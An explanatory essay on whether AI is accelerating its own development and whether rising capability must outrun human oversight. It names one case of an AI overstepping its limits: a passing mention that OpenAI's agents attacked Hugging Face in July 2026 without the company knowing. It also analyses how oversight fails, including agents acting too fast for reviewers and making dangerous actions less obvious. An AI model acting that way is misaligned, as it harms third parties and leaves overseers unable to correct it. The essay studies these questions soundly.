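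Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme model in which computing power limits the gains from better algorithms. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and T training computing power. The usual model is that capability equals A × T. In the extreme model, it equals T times the smaller of A and T. If both are 10, capability is 100 in either model. If automated researchers then raise A to 1,000, capability rises to 10,000 in the usual model but stays at 100 in the extreme one, where only more computing power can raise it.

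They also offer a less discouraging explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for and find algorithms that suit a fixed amount. We can't tell from the record how hard that would be, since laboratories have had little reason to try.

Data could run short too. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Some of these gains are hard to repeat. Once a company has filtered the low-quality text out of its training data, it can't get the same benefit again. But companies can keep producing tasks for later stages of training, and AI can help design them. This should work best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and less well where it takes months to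 find out whether a decision was right.

### Human judgement

Some tasks may remain for people because AI lacks what researchers call taste, the ability to tell which problems and results are worth pursuing. How much this limits research depends heavily on how many tasks are left. If a company has AI labour equivalent to 100 times its human staff, but AI can do only half the research tasks, Tadepalli's formula gives a total research capacity of about 5.5 times what the staff could manage alone. This rises to about 68 times if AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, and to about 101 times at 99 per cent, where hardly any of the labour is wasted.

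A bottleneck of this kind can therefore ease very quickly. A company could run large numbers of automated researchers for years with disappointing results, then see its research speed up more than twelvefold when AI goes from doing half the tasks to doing nine-tenths of them. But if the last few tasks are the hardest to automate, research may stay close to the limit set by human work, even though AI does nearly everything else. In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks done by humans shrinks at a steady rate as technology advances. This assumption simplifies the mathematics but is hard to verify in advance.

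### Chips, energy and money

Much of the recent growth in AI has depended on adding hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every seven months. Keeping this up requires factories, power stations and data centres, and better software can't make these much faster to build. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

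Budgets can't triple every year for long either. A hypothetical company that spent $100 billion a year on AI and tripled that each year would be spending over $24 trillion a year after five years, most of the annual output of the United States. AI would have to add enormously to the economy to pay for this.

A shortage of new chips wouldn't by itself end a self-sustaining acceleration, which doesn't depend on them. The shortage would matter most if labour and computing power are complements. Human-led progress would then slow because laboratories could no longer scale up, and automated researchers couldn't make up for the slowdown.

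### Growth in some skills and not others

AI is likely to help more with some parts of model development than with others. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each take 50 hours, and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that step ten times as fast cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, and no further speedup can bring it below 50. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth to come in spurts, each ending when the step that hasn't been sped up takes most of the time. Some steps also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can run at most twice as fast on that chip.

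They expect the largest gains where results are quick and easy to check. An automated test can show at once whether new code runs faster, but laboratories may need an expensive training run to find out whether a new model design is better. Progress could therefore speed up in mathematics and programming but not in the work that makes up most of the economy, where results are harder to check. Even then, AI can keep speeding up its own development, because that depends only on the skills that help with AI research.

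Narrow growth might spread to other fields. A system working only to raise benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while in use, and either discovery would help in almost every field. Narrow growth could also be hard for outsiders to detect, because economic output and everyday usefulness might rise only gradually while capability accelerates inside a laboratory.

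### From local ceilings to physical limits

Capability may have a ceiling even if no input runs short. Ord lists several possible ceilings, and the lowest could be quite low. The first system in a series may have some weakness that its successors inherit and can't remove, or growing complexity may make each system harder to improve. Training data may lack knowledge that people never write down. The best neural network could fall well short of the best possible algorithm, and the best silicon chip well short of what physics allows.

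*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) turns limits on power, cooling and the movement of data into mathematical caps on the rate of improvement. If a cap is tight enough, singular growth is impossible. One limit comes from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a data centre with a gigawatt of power could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second.

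Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which limits how many operations a conventional computer can perform with a given amount of energy. Present AI chips are far from this limit. They use roughly half a trillionth of a joule per arithmetic operation, over a hundred million times the minimum for a single bit. An operation involves many bits, so the true room for improvement is smaller, but it is probably still very large. The limit also doesn't prevent programs from making better use of each operation.

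The sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and expanding beyond it would be slow. More resources also can't remove every limit. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some facts, would lose some games from a bad enough position, and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. Ord warns against assuming that every explosion would end at such limits. An explosion might stop much lower, and different explosions might stop at different levels.

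### Thorstad's objections and some replies

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI systems would grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks a claim this strong needs very strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to doubt it: good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and physical resources are limited. In games such as chess, exponential increases in computing power have also produced only roughly linear gains in players' ratings.

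He also argues that the best-known philosophical defences, by Chalmers and Bostrom, don't supply the missing evidence. Their arguments may give reasons to expect that an AI system could design a somewhat better one, or that some early improvements would be easy. But the hypothesis requires the acceleration to last while intelligence increases many times over, and early success is little evidence that it would.

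New ideas get harder to find as research advances, but this doesn't rule out accelerating growth in AI capability, and every recent model of that growth already allows for the increasing difficulty. A well-known 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes over 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That is a little over four doublings of the workforce, while density doubled about twenty times over the same period. If the chips themselves had been doing the research, their numbers and speed would have grown far more than the difficulty of the work.

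The same progress in chess is linear in rating points and exponential on another scale. A reply based on Ord's work is that neither scale suits this argument, which depends on how much a gain in capability speeds up research. Chess ratings don't show whether that effect is large or small.

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates are consistent with the need for experiments stopping an explosion almost immediately, and nobody has better data. His demand for strong evidence is also fair against Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It has less force against Tadepalli, who claims only about even odds of acceleration.

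### How high is the ceiling?

He argues against an increase of several orders of magnitude, so someone could accept all of his arguments and still expect AI to pass human ability by a smaller margin. There is little reason to think that the ceiling lies near human level. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million of them. Brains also had to fit through a birth canal and grow from a limited supply of food. Chess programs passed the best human players in the 1990s and kept improving for decades. In some fields, such as predicting the weather months ahead, the ceiling may be only a little above what people can do, because the task is nearly impossible for anyone.

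Growth that follows an S-shaped curve also levels off with little warning. In the simplest version, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling that capability has reached. The rate is still 99 per cent of its original value when capability is at 1 per cent of the ceiling, and 90 per cent when capability is at 10 per cent. If capability initially doubled four times a year, it would go from 10 per cent of the ceiling to 50 per cent in less than ten months.

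Suppose that in the example with the three-month floor, the makers can oversee systems up to 100 times as capable as the first one. Capability passes that level after about four and a half years, whether the ceiling is a thousand or a billion times the starting level. A ceiling would stop the growth in time only if it were below 100 times the starting level.

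## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Companies hold most of the evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research, and they have commercial reasons to keep it private. In the autumn of 2026 one of them, Anthropic, let outside researchers from METR examine its records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the speedup.

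### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for models it had not released, past figures on the efficiency of its algorithms, records of staff numbers and computing power, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees on agreed subjects, which excluded the most sensitive ones.

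METR then wrote a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything that was not public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on missing evidence. It acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement far more than is ideal.

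Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster too. This worry is reasonable, but it means the strongest evidence for the speed-up is the least likely to become public.

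Both sides had other interests. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

### Two years of progress in one

METR's main measure is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In one year the company made about as much progress on benchmarks as it had in the previous two years.

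The confidence interval reflects statistical uncertainty under one method of analysis. Other methods give a wider range, as the table shows.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the AECI | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range when METR analysed the benchmarks in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other laboratories' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for well-defined tasks | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

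*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights the figure of 1.4. The drop to 1.4 may be partly because Anthropic started slowly. Suppose the industry used to gain 15 points a year while Anthropic gained 10, and Anthropic now gains 19. Anthropic's pace would be 1.9 times its own old pace but only about 1.3 times the industry's old pace. Part of the acceleration would then be Anthropic catching up. METR lists Anthropic's unusually slow growth between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons its estimate may be too high.

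Another reason is that the AECI mainly covers tasks whose answers a program or another model can check. Anthropic may also have tuned its models too closely to the tests. But the index has sometimes understated how much more useful models were becoming in practice, and METR saw hints that some growth rates had recently risen further.

Anthropic had already published lower estimates. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that in September the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. These estimates cover overlapping periods, so the differences between them do not necessarily show acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its figure is higher than 1.7 because it includes newer models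 that Anthropic had not released.

Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. METR initially assumed that a large acceleration was unlikely, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growing computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

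The computing power Anthropic used for training was already growing before October 2025, and that growth contributed to the earlier pace of progress. It could explain a doubling of that pace only if the growth had sped up. METR had figures for training computing power in many areas of the company's work and is confident that faster scaling was not the cause.

If so, research probably sped up by a factor of more than 1.9. Suppose half of the old progress came from growing computing power and half from better methods. If computing power kept contributing at the same rate, methods would have to improve 2.8 times as fast to bring the total to 1.9 (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.9).

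Even if faster growth in training is ruled out, the acceleration could have causes other than AI, such as extra researchers, more chips for experiments or an unusually good idea. METR thinks such causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It tentatively estimates that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. On the simplest reading, the acceleration is the 0.9 that Anthropic has added to its old pace of 1, with AI supplying about 0.7 and other causes about 0.2. Without AI, the company would still have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

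The 80 per cent figure is much less certain than the 1.9 figure. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. There was also no comparison group, because no similar company was doing the same research without AI.

People at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting them. AI systems had not yet carried out any major, high-impact part of model training on their own, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. This fits the argument that AI can speed up research without fully automating it. It also means that human researchers still choose the direction and could limit the pace of research if the assistance gets much better.

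METR also found no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This finding bears directly on whether a shortage of experiments would stop an explosion almost at once, which Whitfill and Wu's data couldn't show. But METR is not confident in its finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. And even if no shortage holds back research when AI doubles its pace, one could if AI made it ten times as fast.

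### Twelve times as productive?

Anthropic employees' own estimates are much higher than METR's. In informal Slack polls, they said the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives 12 times as the average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with the Claude Mythos 5 model.

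METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. The exponent λ in Jones's research equation accounts for the second problem. If λ is 0.3, twelve times as much research labour makes progress only 2.1 times as fast. So a 12-fold speedup for individuals and a 2-fold speedup for the company could both be right, although nobody has measured λ at Anthropic.

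There are also good reasons to doubt the 12. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, when the tools had made them 19 per cent slower. Those tools were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown may be out of date, but the misjudgement is still a reason to be wary of people's own estimates. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

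Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Favaro and Clark, offers measures that depend less on opinion. By May, Claude, the company's family of AI models, had written more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its software, up from the low single digits in early 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the number of lines rather than their value. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if each line is worth as much as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. One common type of model multiplies code by everything else, with each raised to the power of its weight. If code has a weight of one third and the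 rest stays the same, eight times as much code doubles total output, because the cube root of 8 is 2.

Other people at METR disagree with Kwa, and his conclusion depends heavily on his assumption about the value of each line of code. When code takes less effort to write, people write code that previously wasn't worth the effort. Anthropic gives an example from April 2026, when Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its previous level. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years, but without Claude, probably nobody would have done it. The fixes were useful, but counting them as four years of ordinary research would exaggerate their effect on the next model.

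Anthropic's tests of research skill are closer to the feedback loop. In one, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. But Claude is given the goal, and a timer immediately shows whether a change worked, so this is the kind of work where AI should improve first.

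In a broader test, a team of Claude agents worked on the open problem of how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers working for about a week closed 23 per cent of the gap between the starting performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, an important limitation if the aim is to speed up the development of those models.

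Anthropic also examined 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It had various models propose a next step, and another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, graded the proposals. The best model's proposal was rated better than the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The improvement between models is more informative than the comparison with people. Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so the results don't show that Claude has better judgement than they do.

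### Research that AI "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated from the data that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

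The share of projects that Claude leads can rise even if it takes over nothing that people used to do. Suppose staff lead 100 projects, and Claude then starts 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude now leads 26 per cent of all projects, but people still lead the same 100. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, so the figure would be inflated if Claude tends to overrate its own contribution. And if the last tasks are the hardest to automate, a straight-line extrapolation will give a date that is too early.

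OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

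OpenAI defined the milestone, chose how to measure it and announced that the company had reached it. Other people can't easily check the claim, though it may still be true. The milestone also describes what a system can do, not how much faster OpenAI is improving its models as a result. If an AI intern saves a researcher two days but its work takes two days to check, research moves no faster.

Companies may also understate how much AI is speeding up its own development. METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with the private version and other internal data, and found that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

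### The 15 per cent threshold

Even if AI is speeding up its own development, the acceleration might depend on a constant supply of new chips and staff. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the acceleration could continue without them. On their calibration, growth sustains itself if each one-point rise in a model's ECI score makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, and they think it has been rising.

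The threshold follows from requiring the feedback loops to add up to more than 1. Suppose, with figures invented to reproduce the 15 per cent, that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds three ECI points and makes the next doubling 1.52 times as hard. To keep the same pace with the same staff and computing power, research has to become 1.52 times as productive over those three points. That requires a gain of about 15 per cent a point, because 1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 is about 1.52.

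At 9 per cent a point, research becomes only 1.30 times as productive, so the growth rate falls by about 15 per cent with each doubling and progress gradually slows.

Reports of productivity can be converted into the same unit. If engineers become four times as productive while the ECI rises by 16 points, their productivity grows by about 9 per cent per point. Growth of 15 per cent per point would make them more than nine times as productive over the same rise. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the engineers' reports, which are subject to all the doubts about staff surveys.

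METR's assessment came out seven weeks after this calculation. A doubling of the pace does not prove that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the threshold applies when staff and computing power stay fixed, and Anthropic was still adding computing power. In the invented example, if extra staff and chips offset all of the rising difficulty, a gain of 9 per cent a point makes the next doubling 30 per cent faster. The same gain from AI would fade if staff and chips stayed fixed.

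Two other findings narrow the gap between the estimate and the threshold. The Slack polls suggest that productivity doubled between two models, which would be a gain of 15 per cent per ECI point if the models were five points apart, and more if they were closer. METR also saw no strong diminishing returns. If each doubling of efficiency made the next only 1.3 times as hard, a gain of 9 per cent per point would already be enough to reach the threshold. But METR barely trusts the polls, and it has little confidence in the assessment of bottlenecks behind the second finding. The estimate of 9 per cent now looks more likely to be too low than too high, though there is still no good evidence that the true figure has passed the threshold.

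Better data exist inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues listed what they most wanted from these companies: how fast algorithms improve inside the laboratories, how spending divides among staff, data and computing power, and how many technical advances come from AI. METR saw Anthropic's figures on algorithmic efficiency and on which staff had contributed to progress, so Anthropic could probably supply some of this information. But these are presumably the numbers it most worries would help competitors.

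### What outsiders can see

Public measures show a smaller speedup. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the best score on the public ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. That is slightly faster, but far from double the rate.

Progress on the public index had sped up earlier. Epoch found that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, almost the same ratio as METR's 1.9. AI wrote very little of Anthropic's code at that time, so the pace can nearly double without AI doing much of the research. People can have the same effect by discovering a new method.

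Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports this explanation. Its researchers fitted several curves to four measures of capability, including straight lines and curves that steepen towards infinity, and tested how well each predicted results that were not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

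Time horizons have a similar history. *When AI builds itself* says they double about every four months, down from seven. But in its three examples, the horizon grew from four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that, which is a 22-fold increase in the first year and an eightfold one in the second. Horizons are too imprecise for three models to establish a slowdown, but these examples don't establish that the growth rate keeps rising either.

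The post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It expected the slowdown because of limits on scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. A company that uses 1 per cent of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold without buying more chips, by raising the share to half. After that, the amount can grow only about as fast as the total supply of computing power.

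In a September 2026 post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam interpreted the trend in results on a set of real research tasks from OpenAI as flat. If AI were becoming much better at research, these results would probably improve.

Naam's objection is strong against the claim that an explosion is visibly under way, but weaker against METR's more limited claim of a rough doubling at one company on well-defined tasks. Naam and METR could both be right if the growth so far is mostly in a narrow set of skills whose results are easy to check.

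Public measures also leave out the newest systems. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released. thezvi argues that the unreleased models' scores rule out one explanation of the public record, which is a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the usual pace. The scores do make that explanation less likely, but they cover only a few recent models and come from the company that built them.

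### A single step or a rising rate

METR's figure of 1.9 compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace afterwards, so it can't show whether AI sped up research once or whether each speedup is leading to another.

The invented figures below show why. In each case, a company that used to gain 2.5 index points a quarter gains 20 in a year, twice its old pace.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Whole year | Next quarter |
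|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Rising rate | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 20 | 7.5 |
| Temporary spurt | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 20 | 2.5 |

By the next quarter, the company whose rate is rising is gaining three times as much as the one whose spurt has ended. But companies release models at irregular intervals, and each score has some error, so a year of real data is much harder to interpret than the table.

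METR's account of the causes gives some reason to expect a rising rate. If other factors mattered most in late 2025 and AI mattered most a year later, AI's contribution grew during the year. The total could have stayed near 1.9 because the other factors shrank while the feedback loop from AI grew stronger. METR thinks there is a significant risk that further progress will bring even faster acceleration.

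However, AI's contribution could level off. Once Claude writes nearly all the code, writing a larger share of it can't speed up development much. Further acceleration would have to come from better code, better experiments or better choices about what to try. Anthropic expects some of this to happen. It argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this work well. It also argues that research judgement may be another skill that models learn.

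More results over the coming year should help. McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its own pace within weeks. Data on how the pace has changed from quarter to quarter, along with the numbers of staff and chips behind it, would be more useful than a single new speed-up figure, which would settle little.

Existing tests may become too easy to show whether AI progress is speeding up. In spring 2026, METR could establish only that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, because METR's tasks were too short to measure more. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. When a model completes nearly every task in a test, its successor can score only slightly higher, however much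 better it is. Progress could then appear to slow even while it accelerates, until researchers build harder tests.

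## Must growing capability exceed what its makers can manage?

Even clear evidence that AI development is accelerating wouldn't show that people must lose control of it, because their capacity for oversight can grow too. Capability will eventually exceed oversight capacity if capability rises without limit and oversight capacity either has a limit or shrinks relative to capability by at least some fixed percentage every year. This conclusion follows mathematically from the two premises, but either premise could be false.

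Capability might level off before it reaches the limit of what its makers can oversee, though there is little reason to expect such a low ceiling. The makers might also stop increasing it. Or their capacity for oversight might keep up, since it includes testing tools, records, staff and other AI systems, all of which can improve.

Capability can grow faster than oversight capacity every year and still never exceed it. Suppose the makers can oversee systems ten times as capable as their present one. Relative to oversight capacity, capability grows by a factor of 2 in the first year, by the square root of 2 (about 1.41) in the second, by the square root of that in the third, and so on. The product of these factors never exceeds 4, so capability never closes the tenfold gap.

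### When capability passes oversight

The figures below are invented. Oversight capacity starts at ten times the capability of a company's best system and doubles every year. Capability doubles every four months in one case and every eight months in the other.

| Year | Oversight capacity | Capability, 3 doublings a year | Capability, 1.5 doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 8 | 2.8 |
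| 2 | 40 | 64 | 8 |
| 4 | 160 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 6 | 640 | 262,144 | 512 |
| 7 | 1,280 | 2.1 million | 1,448 |

Capability passes oversight capacity after about 1.7 years in the faster case and about 6.6 years in the slower one. Each time is the initial lead, measured in doublings, divided by the difference between the two growth rates. A tenfold lead is 3.32 doublings, so the faster case takes 3.32/(3 − 1) years and the slower one 3.32/(1.5 − 1).

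Halving the pace of capability therefore gives the makers four times as long, because it cuts the difference in growth rates from 2 doublings a year to 0.5. If capability slowed to one doubling a year, it would never catch up with oversight capacity. A bigger initial lead helps much less. In the faster case, starting oversight capacity at 100 times capability instead of ten would delay the crossing only until year 3.3. These dates aren't forecasts, since nobody has measured oversight capacity on such a scale.

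The example also assumes that oversight improves over time regardless of what AI can do. Suppose instead that it improves because AI does, with each 1 per cent rise in capability raising oversight capacity by a fixed percentage, the elasticity. If the elasticity is 0.5, a tenfold lead for oversight disappears once capability has risen 100-fold. At 0.9 the lead lasts until capability has risen ten-billion-fold, and at 1 or more capability never catches up. With an elasticity below 1, slowing AI down delays the point at which capability overtakes oversight but can't prevent it, because that point depends on the level of capability rather than the date. Real oversight probably improves both over time and as AI does.

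### Slow people and fast machines

Wiener (1960) pointed out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people may understand a machine in principle and still be too slow to control it. He allowed that people could perhaps eventually understand any machine they build, but the machine may finish its task long before they understand it, so their criticism comes too late. In one of his examples, the owner of an automated bottle factory goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

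Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but the brain gets no information about their position, so the patient can't stand up. A way to stop the machine is useless to people who don't know they need to stop it. OpenAI was in much the same situation in July 2026, when it didn't know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

Wiener's other example is programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He wrote that they had escaped from their makers' "completely effective control". This is less alarming than it sounds, because the makers could still switch the programs off.

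An AI agent's speed defeats human oversight only if the agent may act without waiting for approval. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a reviewer can check 20. If one action in a hundred is irreversible, the reviewer can check all ten of those in advance and leave the rest. If the agent becomes ten times as fast, the company needs five reviewers, or the agent has to wait. Oversight therefore costs more as agents get faster, and a company under competitive pressure may decide not to pay for it, but it remains possible. Identifying the dangerous actions is a harder problem, and a more capable agent can make them less obvious.

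Wiener also thought that people want both full intelligence and full obedience from machines, as slaveholders did from slaves, and that these demands conflict. He pictured a clever Greek slave who ends up running the life of his duller Roman master. This argument is weaker than the one about speed. Slaves have a reason to resist because slavery keeps them from living their own lives, but whether an AI agent has any comparable reason depends on how its makers trained it.

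### Ashby's law

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a limit on control that applies however fast a regulator acts. Under his law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the number of different responses available to a regulator limits how far it can narrow the range of results from different disturbances. Suppose 12 different faults can occur, and any given response leads to a different result for each fault. A regulator with three responses can't reduce the possible results below four (12 divided by 3). Getting the same result every time takes 12 responses.

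An agent's makers can prevent any number of harmful acts with only two responses, letting it run and stopping it, as long as they recognise the acts in time. This is because stopping an agent has much the same result whatever it was about to do. Ashby's law of requisite variety seems to imply that makers lose control once an agent can do more things than they have responses for, but the law assumes that different acts need different responses, and that assumption doesn't hold for an off-switch.

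Switching an agent off also stops its useful work. Makers who want to correct an agent while it keeps working need a wider range of responses, and Ashby's law then applies to them in full. But the law doesn't require a person to supply every response. Ashby's last chapter is about amplifying regulation by building machines that do the regulating.

### Can any program recognise harm?

If an off-switch is enough once people recognise the danger, control depends on telling harmful programs from harmless ones. No procedure can do this for every program, as Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021).

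Their proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain the difficulty with a librarian who compiles a catalogue showing which books will have a sequel. One author looks up his own book and does the opposite of whatever the entry predicts, so no catalogue can correctly predict whether his book will have a sequel.

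The proof about harm then takes four steps:

1. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and does something harmful if T ever stops.
3. The new program harms people if T stops, and otherwise it doesn't.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since no program can do that for every T, the checker can't exist.

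The proof is sound, but it concerns every possible program, including programs written to defeat the checker. It doesn't show that any particular AI system is impossible to check. A program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless, and anyone can confirm it. The proof also allows for a checker that approves only programs it can prove harmless and rejects all others. Such a checker would reject many harmless programs, but makers could build systems that pass.

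An example in the paper now illustrates the difference. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping, and no general method can identify one. When Alfonseca and colleagues were writing, no one had managed to analyze about 40 programs with only five internal states. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, though the six-state case looks far harder.

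These programs are tiny, so even a program with little capability can be hard to analyse. A far more capable system might be easier to check if its makers designed it to be checked. The proof therefore doesn't identify a level of capability at which oversight must fail. A similar objection applies to *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which uses related theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable. People can't predict a chess program's moves without running it, but they know it will only play chess.

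### Systems designed for checking

Melo and colleagues accept the proof and conclude that makers should build systems from parts with proven properties and combine those parts only in ways that preserve the properties. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computing for each input, so it always stops. In principle its makers could test every input, but even a 100-bit input has more than 10³⁰ possible values. A more practical design adds a filter after the network that checks each output and replaces any that fails with a harmless one.

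Running a model in a loop, as companies do when they turn it into an agent, can undo the guarantee because the loop may never end. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, suggests a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. It adds that stopping doesn't make an agent safe, but only makes it possible in principle to determine whether it is.

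The filter shifts the problem to writing the rule it applies. Melo and colleagues assume that somebody can write a program that judges whether an output is acceptable, and they call writing it the main practical difficulty. This may be manageable for a system that only schedules trains, but nobody has such a program for an agent that writes software and sends emails.

Alfonseca and colleagues expected this reply and thought it wouldn't help, because a machine that works on epidemics, poverty or climate change couldn't do that work under the restrictions that make it possible to verify train software. They may be right about a single machine that does everything, though they assert this rather than prove it. Makers could use several limited systems instead. Oversight has also never required perfect proof, and Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people already run billions of programs without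 any formal guarantee of safety.

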